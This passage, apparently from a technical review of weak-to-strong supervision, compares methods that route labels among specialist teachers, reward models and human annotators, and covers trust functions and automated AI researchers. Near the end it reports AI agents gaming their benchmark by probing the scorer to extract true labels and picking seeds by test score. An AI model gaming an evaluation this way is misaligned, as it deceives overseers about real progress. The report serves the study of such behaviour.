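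Jeon and colleagues don't explain how they divided ImageNet, which has no cameras or hospitals to divide it by. The published PGR implies that the seven teachers averaged about 55%, the same as the generalists. But by the same arithmetic, if two specialists each covered half of the classes and four each covered a quarter, the seven teachers would average only 36% even if every specialist were perfect on its own classes. So either the specialists weren't divided by class or the baseline wasn't their accuracy on the whole test. The student scored 68.60% in either case, but the kind of specialisation that produced this score depends on which explanation is true.

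Teachers that are better than the generalists have the opposite effect. In another test, Jeon and colleagues used three different architectures for the teachers, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet. On Camelyon17, co-supervised learning reached 63.8% accuracy and RAVEN 63.9%, but their PGRs were −2.7 and 10.5. Co-supervised learning looks much worse by PGR because its teachers must have averaged about 65% accuracy, against 60% for RAVEN's.

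PGR can be hard to interpret even with one teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found no meaningful pattern in how PGR varied between weak models, and *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats it as invalid when the teacher outperforms the ceiling. Comparing the students' accuracy on the same test is a safer way to compare methods of combining teachers.

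### Results on text

The first five rows of this table involve a distribution shift, and the last two use reviews by familiar reviewers. All values are accuracies in percent.

| Task and student | Naive | Three generalists, equal weights | Co-supervised | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.60 | 68.45 | 69.95 | 71.14 | 72.15 |
| Amazon, Qwen2.5-7B | 67.69 | 67.64 | 67.60 | 70.15 | 70.78 |
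| Amazon, Qwen2.5-14B | 70.97 | 70.52 | 70.98 | 71.34 | 75.66 |
| Medical, Meditron-7B | 26.00 | 25.70 | 25.30 | 26.50 | 27.60 |
| Medical, Meditron-70B | 27.57 | 26.08 | 25.22 | 27.73 | 36.37 |
| Amazon (familiar), Llama-3.1-8B | 70.23 | 70.33 | 69.97 | 70.44 | 71.33 |
| Amazon (familiar), Qwen2.5-7B | 68.61 | 68.50 | 68.56 | 68.94 | 69.42 |

Co-supervised learning clearly beat the naive baseline in only the first of the seven rows. Its PGR there was 44.77, compared with 10.88 for one teacher and 6.95 for the ensemble. The 1.35-point accuracy gain is large compared with the variation of 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs, but it didn't carry over to the Qwen models or to the same Llama models on familiar reviewers.

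For the medical questions, the teachers trained on Indian exams and then labelled questions from US exams. The US questions come from *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) and have four options each, so guessing gives 25%. With Meditron-7B as the student, the teachers scored 25.7% and the ceiling was only 27.6%. Co-supervised learning's PGR of −23.2 is almost no evidence about the method, because the student scored just 0.4 points below the teachers, or about five questions if the test was the dataset's standard set of 1,273.

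The result with Meditron-70B is more informative because the ceiling was 36.4%. The student trained by the specialists scored 25.2%, about what guessing would give, while the student trained by one teacher scored 27.6%, a difference of only about 30 questions on the standard test. The plain ensemble also did worse than the single teacher, so the problem may be partly due to using several teachers this close to chance.

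### Other teachers and other students

Giving every method the same specialists removes the problem with PGR, because the methods then share a baseline. Jeon and colleagues did this in the test described earlier, in which RAVEN learned from specialists. Co-supervised learning had an average PGR of 1.05 in that test, compared with 5.46 for plain averaging and 10.49 for RAVEN.

| Accuracy (%) | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
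|---|---|---|---|
| Average teacher | 53.80 | 67.04 | 21.35 |
| Naive | 48.41 | 68.98 | 21.61 |
| Plain average | 55.20 | 69.00 | 24.00 |
| Co-supervised | 47.40 | 70.50 | 24.40 |

The whole deficit comes from iWildCam. On the other two datasets, co-supervised learning was slightly ahead of plain averaging. This may be because the naive student was about 5 points less accurate than the average teacher on iWildCam, but at least as accurate on the other two. If co-supervised learning began with a similar student, then on iWildCam it used a student less accurate than the average teacher to choose between teachers. The main image test doesn't follow this pattern, though, so it may be a coincidence.

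Jeon and colleagues also tried eight other pairs of teacher and student models, and co-supervised learning had a lower PGR than the naive baseline in all eight:

| Teacher → student | Naive | Plain ensemble | Co-supervised | RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 → Qwen2.5-7B | 29.53 | 29.07 | −69.89 | 29.82 |
| GPT-2 → Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.04 | 11.08 | −77.34 | 11.94 |
| GPT-2 → Llama-3.1-8B | 16.66 | 14.00 | 14.32 | 20.97 |
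| GPT-2 → Llama-3.2-1B | 3.26 | 15.42 | −51.69 | 15.90 |
| ResNet18 → DINO ViT-S/8 | 20.24 | 29.19 | 9.47 | 31.47 |
| ResNet18 → DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 27.39 | 24.23 | 11.61 | 29.82 |
| SqueezeNet → DINO ViT-S/8 | 14.22 | 16.85 | 1.53 | 18.79 |
| SqueezeNet → DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 14.26 | 16.24 | 0.99 | 22.93 |

These are averages over several tasks, and Jeon and colleagues don't report the underlying accuracies. The large negative numbers for text could come from a single task with a tiny gap between the teacher and the ceiling. If the teacher is 1 point below the ceiling and the student is 2 points below the teacher, that task's PGR is −200, and averaging it with a task at 40 gives −80.

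The image results are harder to dismiss. Better teachers could lower the PGR without making the student any worse, as on Camelyon17 with mixed architectures. For example, if the generalists score 40%, the ceiling is 80% and the naive student scores 48%, the PGR is 20. For a student of specialists to score the same 48% with a PGR of about 9.5, its teachers would have to average nearly 45%. Specialists, which train on fewer domains, seem unlikely to be that much better than generalists for all four image pairs.

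### How far to trust the comparison

Jeon and colleagues had an interest in RAVEN doing well, though they tuned every method by grid search and built on Liu and Alahi's own code. But another of their baselines, a Bayesian method for several teachers, did very badly. On ImageNet its student scored 49.98%, below its teachers' 54.90%, and on familiar Amazon reviews its PGR was as low as −263. The method may really be that fragile, or they may have adapted it poorly.

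Co-supervised learning also had advantages in the main comparison. It had more teachers than the ensemble, and it was the only method that used domain labels, which it needed to build the specialists. A supervisor who didn't know which hospital or camera each training example came from couldn't have set it up this way.

However, distribution shift causes problems for a method that relies on the student's guesses. The student's first teacher is a generalist working on unfamiliar data. Burns and colleagues found that naively trained students in many cases agree with their teacher more often than the teacher is right, so they must share some of its mistakes. On FMoW, a student trained this way is wrong on about three-quarters of the images, and the method then uses its predictions to choose which specialist to trust.

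Average accuracy may also hide the benefits of specialists. *WILDS* scores iWildCam with a measure that weights rare and common species equally, and it scores Amazon reviews by accuracy on the reviewers for whom a model does poorly. Jeon and colleagues report average accuracy, so a specialist that helped with a rare animal would barely change the result.

They also don't report how accurate the routed labels were, or how accurate they would have been if an oracle had chosen among the same specialists. A low score could therefore mean that the student chose the wrong specialist or that no specialist had the right answer. A better router could help only in the first case.

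## Routing preference judgments among reward models and human annotators

Much of a language model's training depends on judgments about which of two answers is better. These judgments can come from *reward models*, which score answers automatically, or from people, and a router can decide which teacher judges each pair. Routers that choose between reward models have usually beaten the best single reward model by only a point or two, if at all. Sending only the hardest pairs to people greatly reduces the number of human labels needed, but the experiments assume those labels are correct.

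### Why reward models have different strengths

A reward model is usually a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the model's probability that the first is better is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so a lead of 2 means a probability of 88%.

A program can check a number or run code, but simple rules often can't capture complex human preferences, as Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. Reward models learn these preferences from examples, and their strengths differ. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) compared four small reward models on pairs of responses that at least one of them judged correctly. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, was right on 90% of the mathematics pairs, compared with 81% for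 the best model overall, but it was almost 7 percentage points worse than that model on factual questions.

Leaderboard scores aren't enough to choose a reward model. Liu and colleagues found that as scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on newer benchmarks didn't consistently improve.

### LASeR: a bandit that chooses the reward model

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, choose a reward model while the student trains. They use a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, using a description of the current case, and sees the payoff only of the option it picked. The student is Llama-3-8B, and the options are four reward models with 7 billion parameters each. For each batch of 16 prompts, the procedure is:

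1. Average the student's internal representations of the prompts into one vector, c. This is the context.
2. Give each reward model k the score c·θ_k + α√(cᵀA_k⁻¹c), and choose the highest. The first term predicts the payoff. The second is a bonus for models with little record on prompts like these.
3. Have the chosen model rank the student's own answers, and train the student on the resulting pairs. The training method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, compared with an earlier copy of the student.
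4. Take the negative of the training loss, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, as the payoff.
5. Add ccᵀ to A_k and the payoff times c to b_k, then recompute θ_k = A_k⁻¹b_k.

Suppose every batch has the same context, c = 1, with α = 1, and that each A starts at 1 and each b at 0. A reward model with a total payoff of 5.4 over eight batches has a predicted payoff of 5.4/9 = 0.60 and a bonus of 0.33, for a score of 0.93. A second model, with a total payoff of 2.0 over three batches, has a score of 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, so the bandit selects it for the next batch. If the payoff on that batch is 0.2, the second model's score drops to 0.89 and the bandit switches back to the first.

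The table shows the student's accuracy in percent on commonsense questions (StrategyQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and exam questions (MMLU).

| Source of the judgments | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random reward model for each batch | 84.37 | 71.99 | 67.85 | 74.74 |
| Highest on the leaderboard | 84.29 | 73.16 | 67.15 | 74.87 |
| Best single model in hindsight | 84.79 | 73.07 | 67.53 | 75.13 |
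| Average of all four scores | 82.96 | 70.94 | 67.04 | 73.65 |
| One learned weight per model | 83.25 | 72.04 | 66.85 | 74.05 |
| Pairs on which the models agree most | 84.03 | 73.85 | 68.35 | 75.41 |
| LASeR | 85.96 | 74.75 | 68.24 | 76.32 |
| LASeR with a bandit that ignores the prompts | 85.58 | 75.04 | 68.56 | 76.39 |

LASeR beat the best single model by 1.2 points, random choice by 1.6 and score averaging by 2.7. Its standard deviation over five runs was below 0.3 points on each task, so random variation in training doesn't explain the gain. The choice of test questions adds more uncertainty, about 1.4 points on the 1,000 GSM8K questions.

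The last row matters most for routing because its bandit keeps one probability per reward model, whatever the prompt, and did just as well. On these tasks, the improvement didn't come from matching reward models to inputs. Averaging 16 prompts into one context may have blurred any differences between the prompts.

The evidence that LASeR matches reward models to prompts is better on WildChat, a collection of real requests to chatbots. LASeR used the Qwen reward model for about half of the mathematics prompts but favoured two others for creative writing, in line with their strengths on RewardBench. An AI judge preferred LASeR's student to one trained with the leaderboard's best model in 56% of comparisons, and to one trained on averaged scores in 73%. But Nguyen and colleagues had already done part of the router's work by using a classifier to sort the prompts so that each batch contained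 only one category.

The bandit learns without true labels. However, the teachers are about the same size as the student, so this is not a clear case of weak supervision.

### BayesianRouter: starting from true labels

Wu and Lu found that LASeR's bandit often settled on one reward model after a few batches. Their method, BayesianRouter, chooses a reward model separately for each pair of answers and starts from what it has learned from true labels.

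The researchers first ran four reward models on 50,402 pairs that people had labelled, and recorded which models were right. They then trained a small language model to predict, from the prompt and both answers, which reward model would judge best. This training produces a vector of weights for each reward model, which the router uses as its initial estimate when the student's training begins. For each new pair, the router draws a random vector near each reward model's current estimate and picks the model whose vector gives the highest score. This method, called *Thompson sampling*, leads the router to sometimes try reward models whose estimates are uncertain. The router again learns from the training loss, this time compared with the batch average.

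The router gives a lot of weight to its initial estimate. With the published settings and a single feature equal to 1, the estimate counts as much as 50 later observations.

The student is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and three of the four reward models have 3 billion parameters or fewer. This setup is closer to weak supervision than LASeR's, although the reward models are trained to judge answers and may do so better than the student.

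The answers a student produces during training have no labels, so Wu and Lu also replayed 2,939 pairs with known labels and counted how often the chosen reward model was right. They left out pairs that all four models got wrong, so oracle routing would score 100%. The table's AlpacaEval column gives the student's win rate against its starting version, and the GSM8K and MMLU columns give its accuracy. These three columns come from ordinary training, and the last column comes from the replay.

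| Source of the judgments | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MMLU | Correct labels in replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for that column | 61.86 | 74.53 | 57.03 | 87.65 |
| Random choice | 58.39 | 73.46 | 56.07 | 84.48 |
| Majority vote | 60.75 | 74.22 | 56.71 | 85.64 |
| LASeR | 60.50 | 74.00 | 56.35 | 85.54 |
| BayesianRouter, training loss only | 60.99 | 74.37 | 56.64 | 85.68 |
| BayesianRouter, true labels only | 61.61 | 74.68 | 56.85 | 87.92 |
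| BayesianRouter, both | 63.23 | 75.66 | 57.39 | 88.23 |

In this test by other researchers, LASeR did worse than the best single reward model on all three benchmarks, and slightly worse than a majority vote. BayesianRouter beat the best single model by 0.4 to 1.4 points. Each lead is small enough to be due to the choice of test questions, but BayesianRouter was ahead every time.

In the replay, starting from true labels raised label accuracy by more than 2 points. Adding the training loss as well raised it by another 0.3 points, or about nine pairs. The complete router's lead over the best single model was only about 17 pairs.

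The router was right on 90.3% of held-out pairs from one of its training datasets, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. This gain is 48% of the possible improvement from routing. On the replayed pairs, which came from a different benchmark, the router that used only true labels achieved about 2% of the possible improvement. So a router can learn which reward model to use when it has true labels for the same kind of data, but what it learned transferred poorly.

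### Does the router favour the easiest teacher?

As with RAVEN's weights, a low training loss may mean only that a teacher's labels are easy to learn. Suppose one reward model is right 85% of the time but uses subtle criteria, while another always prefers the shorter answer. The student could learn to prefer shorter answers within a few batches, so its loss would fall faster with the second teacher and the bandit would choose that teacher more often. LASeR's loss for reasoning tasks makes this worse because it includes a term that is low when the student already assigns the preferred answer a high probability. This term favours reward models that prefer the answers the student was already likely to write.

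Nguyen and colleagues recognise part of the problem, cautioning that the bandit could wrongly favour a reward model built on the same model as the student. One of their experiments comes close to this, since the student was a version of Mistral-7B and one of the reward models, Zephyr, is a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. LASeR still beat Zephyr alone in that experiment, by 60.7% to 59.3% on average, but they don't report how often LASeR chose Zephyr.

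Replacing the training loss with a payoff based on true answers, which was positive if the preferred answer was right and the rejected one wrong, lowered average accuracy from 76.3% to 73.9%, below random choice. But the payoff is zero whenever both answers are right or both are wrong. If a student answers 70% of questions correctly, this happens for at least 58% of randomly chosen pairs, so the result doesn't show that training loss is a better guide than true answers.

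When the researchers added random noise to the reward models' scores, LASeR lost 0.55 points, while using the reward models in turn lost 1.6. But random labels are hard to learn, so a router that relies on the training loss should avoid them easily. A more relevant test added scoring rules that correlate poorly with human judgments but that a student might be able to learn. LASeR lost 0.13 points in that test, while using the reward models in turn lost 2.15. This is the best evidence against the worry, although at least one of the available rules, perplexity, barely distinguished between answers and so might have acted much like noise.

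The replay by Wu and Lu measures the problem more directly. Routers guided only by training loss chose correct labels about 1 percentage point more often than random choice, and 2 percentage points less often than the best single model. They would have done worse than random if they had strongly favoured the worst reward model, which was right 77.6% of the time, so the training-loss signal seems to have been weak rather than harmful. The replay was also short, at about 46 batches if Wu and Lu kept their usual batch size.

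Another version compared the chosen model's loss with the average loss of all four models on the same pair. Label accuracy rose from 85.7% to 87.7%, matching the best single model. This suggests that differences in difficulty between pairs had hidden much of the signal. But a preference label has only two values, so for a given student, a teacher's loss on a pair depends only on whether the teacher's label matches the student's current preference. The comparison therefore rewards agreement with the student, which is the same circularity as in co-supervised learning. It also requires running every reward model on every pair, and avoiding that computation was a main reason to use a router.

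### Using a stronger model as the router

The router needs no training if a capable language model can choose the reward function. In *RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 reads each prompt and the descriptions of the available reward functions, then picks one. If none is suitable, it downloads another reward model or writes a program to check the answer.

The test of the selection step used about 400 prompts and 50 reward models. The best single model passed 87.2% of the prompts, random selection 78.4%, selection by GPT-5.1 90.4%, and oracle routing 93.5%. GPT-5.1 achieved about half of the possible improvement over the best single model, or roughly 13 prompts. Averaging all 50 models' scores passed only 51.5%, but a pass required giving the correct answer more than half of the total probability across four answers, so an average could rank the correct answer first and still fail.

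A Llama-3.1-8B student averaged 41.7 across the benchmarks when trained with RLAR and 39.9 when trained with GPT-5 scoring every answer. RLAR also used about 80% fewer GPT-5 tokens. The comparison with single reward models is less reliable. Three of them produced Qwen3-8B students that scored zero on GSM8K because the students had learned to write their final answers in another dataset's format.

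This method also uses true answers, because its programs can check a response against a reference answer. The router is far more capable than the student, so RLAR can make supervision cheaper but still depends on having a strong supervisor. When the type of task is known in advance, this router may be unnecessary. *AgentOmnia* (2026) uses each task's metadata to decide whether to judge the result with fixed rules, a scoring rubric or both.

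### Which pairs should people judge?

Human and AI annotators differ in cost as well as accuracy, so the router's job is to find the pairs where a human label is worth paying for. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for them by checking where a reward model disagrees with the labels it was trained on:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trains on these labels.
2. The researchers sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label.
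3. They keep the labels with strong agreement, reverse those with the strongest disagreement, and send people some of the other doubtful pairs.
4. The reward model trains again on the retained and human labels, with each human label repeated several times, and the cycle continues.

The final reward model then labels the whole dataset for the student. This router ranks the pairs without true labels, but it treats people's answers as true.

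On HH-RLHF, a set of conversations judged for helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o to 89.6% when humans labelled 6% of the data. Labelling a random 6% would have corrected about 6% of GPT-4o's errors, or 1.5 points. Even if every human label had corrected an error, the direct gain would have been 6 points, so much of the improvement must have come from the reward model generalising. Xu and colleagues also concentrated the human labels in a quarter of the dataset, where the labels covered about 24% of the pairs.

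Accuracy depended on repeating human labels and removing doubtful AI labels, as well as on choosing the right pairs. In a separate test, it reached 87.7% after five rounds with both steps, but only 75.8% without either.

The table shows the percentage of times an AI judge preferred the trained student's answers to those of its starting version. TL;DR is a summarisation dataset.

| Labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
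|---|---|---|
| All from GPT-4o | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o and randomly placed human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human | 55.7 | 60.2 |

Xu and colleagues think RLTHF beat all-human labelling because it removes noisy human labels. But RLTHF's student also learned from labels that a reward model had smoothed. A fairer comparison would use a reward model trained on all the human labels to relabel the data in the same way.

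A reward model's known errors can also show where more labels are needed. For each human-labelled pair that their reward model gets wrong, Liu and colleagues retrieve eight similar pairs for language models to label. If the reward model is right with probability 0.7, they retrieve only three. This router depends on human labels to find where the reward model is weak.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, ask whose preferences most need human labels. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model predicts each person's preferences, and three larger models estimate where it is wrong. If the small model gives an answer probability p of being preferred and the larger models give it μ on average, the expected squared error is

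μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

With p = 0.9, this value is 0.09 if the larger models also give 0.9, but 0.57 if they give 0.3, so the second comparison has much higher priority for a human label. The method can also prioritize people whose preferences the labels represent poorly. In its main setting, a person whose labels have an accuracy score of 0.77 gets about 1.6 times as much weight as a person whose labels score 0.87.

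With human labels for 20% of comparisons, the student recovered 75% to 86% of the average gap between training on all AI labels and training on all true labels. BAL-PM, an earlier selection method, recovered 50% to 59%. But BAL-PM's students scored only 0.3 to 0.5 points lower, which implies the whole gap was roughly one or two points. Ding and colleagues compared several settings on two datasets, and changing whom the method prioritised moved each score by at most 0.13 points.

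Here the AI teacher is the student's starting version, and the router relies on stronger models. A natural alternative would be to label the other 80% with the stronger models' predictions, but the main comparisons all keep the small model's labels.

The human labels in this experiment are simulated from synthetic preferences, so they are correct by definition. Real people supervising a more capable model would make mistakes, probably most often on the hardest pairs. Sending those pairs to people helps only if people judge them better than the AI does. If annotators share a misconception, a method like RLTHF would repeat their wrong labels several times in the training data, and the reward model could make the same mistake on similar pairs.

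## How much a single weak teacher can recover

A single weak teacher can now do much better than the naive baseline that Liu and Alahi used. In 2026, two projects each used one small teacher with better methods for choosing which of its labels to trust, and brought strong students close to the accuracy they reach with true labels. On some tasks, this leaves less than a percentage point of accuracy for specialists to add.

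EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had earlier tried several ways to improve single-teacher training, with less success. Only the auxiliary confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

### Learning which labels to trust

*Trust Functions* uses a small network to estimate the probability that each of the weak teacher's labels is right. The network's input is the teacher's activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. A model's confidence is often misleading on hard questions, and its activations may reveal errors that its confidence does not.

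The network needs true labels for training, but they can come from a different dataset than the one the student will learn from:

1. The teacher answers questions from a benchmark with known answers.
2. The researchers mark each answer right or wrong, and save the activations from the teacher's last layer at the final token of the answer.
3. The network learns to predict the marks from the activations.
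4. The teacher labels new questions, and the network gives each label a trust score.
5. The student trains on the labels with the highest scores.

The researchers measured the network's accuracy by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. On chess puzzles, AUC was 0.96 with activations from the end of the teacher's answer, but 0.74 with activations from the end of the question. AUC also rose with the amount of labelled data, from 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

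### Small gaps on world knowledge

For world knowledge, the network learned from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and then filtered labels for five other multiple-choice benchmarks. The teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, was right 52.6% of the time. The table shows results for a student with 8 billion parameters, which every method trained on the same number of examples.

| Examples used for training | Accuracy (%) | "Recovery" (%) | PGR (%) |
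|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 0 | 76 |
| Random weak labels (naive) | 83.8 | 82 | 96 |
| Labels on which two weak teachers agree | 82.9 | 71 | 93 |
| Labels with high teacher confidence | 83.8 | 82 | 96 |
| The same, after showing the teacher five examples | 84.8 | 95 | 99 |
| Labels with high trust scores | 84.9 | 96 | 99 |
| True labels | 85.2 | 100 | 100 |

The paper's "recovery" measures the gain over the untrained student, whereas PGR measures the gain over the teacher. The untrained student was already far more accurate than its teacher, so it had a PGR of 76% before any training. Recovery is more informative here, but neither measure shows how little was left to gain. The naive student was only 1.4 points below the student trained on true labels, and the trust function reduced that gap to 0.3 points.

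Keeping only the labels on which two weak teachers agreed did worse than keeping labels chosen at random. The same happened with Qwen3 students of 4 and 14 billion parameters, although filtering by agreement helped the larger OLMo2 students by 1.6 to 2 points. These teachers were generalists, so the result isn't direct evidence against specialists, but it shows that filtering by agreement with a second teacher can lower accuracy.

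The trust function's own advantage may also be smaller than it looks. MMLU's training file contains questions from older benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA, which supplied three of the five target datasets. The network may have learned from the true answers to questions that it later filtered. For the Qwen3 teacher, its AUC was above 0.99 on those three datasets, compared with 0.85 and 0.76 on the other two. The researchers attribute the strong transfer to MMLU's size, but overlap would explain this pattern better. Averaged over all eight students, the trust function beat confidence with five examples by 1.3 points on those three datasets and by 0.2 points on the other two.

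### Mathematics and chess

In mathematics, the network learned from one set of problems and filtered the teacher's solutions to a harder set. The researchers then tested the students on AIME, a mathematics competition. When the teacher solved only 4.3% of AIME problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 student improved from 18.9% to 26.0% with naive training, 26.6% with the trust function and 27.4% with true labels.

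Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the training rewards are wrong, so the researchers repeated the test with a Llama student and a Gemma teacher. Naive training lowered the student's accuracy from 45.8% to 43.0%. Filtering the labels with the trust function raised it to 51.1%, close to the 51.7% reached with true labels. This is the clearest evidence that filtering a single teacher's labels can help substantially.

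Chess gave mixed results:

| Teacher and student | Teacher | Naive | Trust function | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-8B | 6.9 | 33.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In the last row, the trust function's "recovery" is 76% because the untrained student scored zero, but its PGR is only 50%. Better supervision might gain the remaining 13 points.

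The Qwen3 students did better with filtered weak labels than with the same number of true labels. For the larger student, this was mostly because of which puzzles the filter kept. About 5% of the filtered labels were wrong, and when the researchers corrected them, the student's score barely changed, at 43.6%. The student trained on true labels for unfiltered puzzles scored 39.9%, so that score is not a ceiling in the usual sense.

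A single weak teacher can also supervise a strong model through a chain of intermediate models. The researchers trained a slightly larger student on the filtered labels, used that student as the next teacher, and repeated this up to the 14-billion-parameter model. That model reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest teacher.

### A trust function for each specialist

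Trust functions transfer poorly between task formats. One trained on chess had an AUC of just 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. Specialists in different kinds of task would therefore each need a trust function trained on labelled data in their own task's format. Even specialists in the same kind of task would probably need separate trust functions, because each one takes a single teacher's activations as input.

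The extra work could be worthwhile because trust scores could also serve as a router, choosing for each input the specialist whose label is most likely to be right. This would avoid the circularity of agreement routing. But in the wolf example, the pets specialist's trust function would have to recognise that "husky" is probably wrong. It could learn this only from labelled photos of animals outside the specialist's field, because training on pets alone would include no such mistakes. The researchers leave systems with several teachers to future work.

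### Automated researchers with one small teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents, all copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, research weak-to-strong training. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, and some of the test data came from sources that weren't in the training data.

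Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. Both used the same teacher and student, so the difference came from how the agents used the teacher's labels and the student's existing knowledge. Co-supervised learning gained about 0.15 in PGR on ImageNet, but that is a different task, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, a weak baseline can understate how much one teacher's labels can recover.

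One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student on the half of the labels in which the teacher was most confident, then on all the labels at half the learning rate. Its PGR was 0.68. A more elaborate method, which reached 0.93, searched the strong model's activations for a direction that seemed to track the truth, gave more weight to weak labels that agreed with it, and combined 16 separately trained students.

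### The EM Posterior method

EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78, is the closest of these methods to routing by agreement. It uses the strong model's own opinion to estimate when the teacher is wrong:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which answer is better, using several prompts and both orders of the answers. Together, these responses give a starting probability for each answer.
2. Describe each example by the teacher's confidence, the strength and consistency of the strong model's preference, and whether the two models agree.
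3. Fit a model of the teacher's errors that depends on this description. Choose the error rates that make the teacher's labels most probable, without using true labels.
4. Combine the starting probability with the teacher's label to get a new soft label.
5. Adjust how sharp the soft labels are, then train the student on them.
6. Use the student's predictions to estimate the teacher's errors again and recompute the labels. Do two rounds of training and re-estimation in total.

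Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. If w is the teacher's label and y is a possible true answer, then

p(y | x, w) ∝ p(w | y, x) × p(y | x)

Suppose the strong model gives answer A a 70% probability of being better and answer B 30%, but the teacher prefers B. The error model estimates that, on examples like this one, the teacher chooses B 80% of the time when B is better and 30% of the time when A is better. The new probability of B is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.21), or 53%, so the teacher's label narrowly reverses the strong model's preference. If the error model's estimates were 60% and 50%, the label would carry little information, and the probability of B would rise only to 34%.

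Agreement routing uses Bayes' rule to choose a teacher, then accepts that teacher's label. EM Posterior treats the teacher's label as evidence about the answer and can reject it. This difference matters most with two classes, where agreement routing allows few corrections. In EM Posterior, one reliable teacher can overturn a weak preference.

EM Posterior is still circular. If the strong model is wrongly 95% sure of A, a B label from the same teacher that was right 80% of the time raises the probability of B to only 12%. The error model also learns partly from the strong model's predictions, so it may underestimate the reliability of a teacher that is often right where the strong model is wrong. EM Posterior has a better starting point than co-supervised learning, because its first predictions come from a model that hasn't yet learned the teacher's mistakes.

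One could extend the method to specialists by fitting a separate error model for each and combining all their labels instead of picking one. The simplest way is to multiply the specialists' probabilities, but this requires their labels to be conditionally independent, which they probably aren't.

### Transfer, production and shortcuts

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, both new tasks. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that the second method relies heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code. They allowed the methods' settings to change for the new tasks, but not the methods themselves.

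The researchers also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The model's preferences between pairs of answers were too weak to correct many labels, though the researchers suspect that better prompting would have elicited more of the model's knowledge. EM Posterior's PGR of 0.78 was well below the agents' best result, although Anthropic describes the Sonnet 4 experiment as a test of the agents' most effective method.

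The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some extracted true labels from the scoring system by changing a single prediction and checking whether PGR rose. Others trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score and used that model to train the next one. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

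Even honest agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the PGR each time, which a real weak supervisor can't do. If 100 equally good methods each had a random error of 0.05 in PGR, the best-scoring one would typically look about 0.12 better than it was. Luck of that size can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, and the results on mathematics suggest that much of the improvement was real, but true labels still guided the search. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested automated researchers' methods for other alignment problems on a held-out benchmark, which is a better check on this kind of selection.

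### Copying what a teacher learned

A weak teacher can also be useful when its answers are worse than the student's. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a student that solved 56.7% of AIME problems and a teacher that solved 51.3%. Training the student to imitate the teacher lowered the student's accuracy to about 50%.

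The researchers then compared the teacher before and after its own reinforcement learning. At each token, they rewarded the student for choices this training had made more likely in the teacher and penalised it for choices the training had made less likely. The student's accuracy rose to 63.1%. The teacher had learned from automatically checked answers, so the student benefited indirectly from true answers, though its own training used none.

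### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair test of specialists has to count all the true labels used, whatever they are used for. *Trust Functions* used them to train its trust function and also to decide how many weak labels to keep. On world knowledge, it kept as many weak labels as the teacher had got right, up to 2,000. All the methods in that comparison got the same number of examples, but none trained the student directly on the labelled data used for the trust function. If eight specialists need labelled data for their trust functions, the generalist setup should be allowed to use the same data in whatever way works best.

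The methods being compared should also use equal computing power, for both teachers and students. One of the agents' best methods, for example, trained 16 students. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* handles the student's side well, because every method had the same prompts, number of student attempts and number of updates. Imitating the four specialists gave an average score of 43.1, learning from the automatic verifier alone gave 47.7, and the proposed combination gave 58.8. But the comparison has no generalist teacher, so it can't show whether four specialists were better than one teacher trained on all four tasks.

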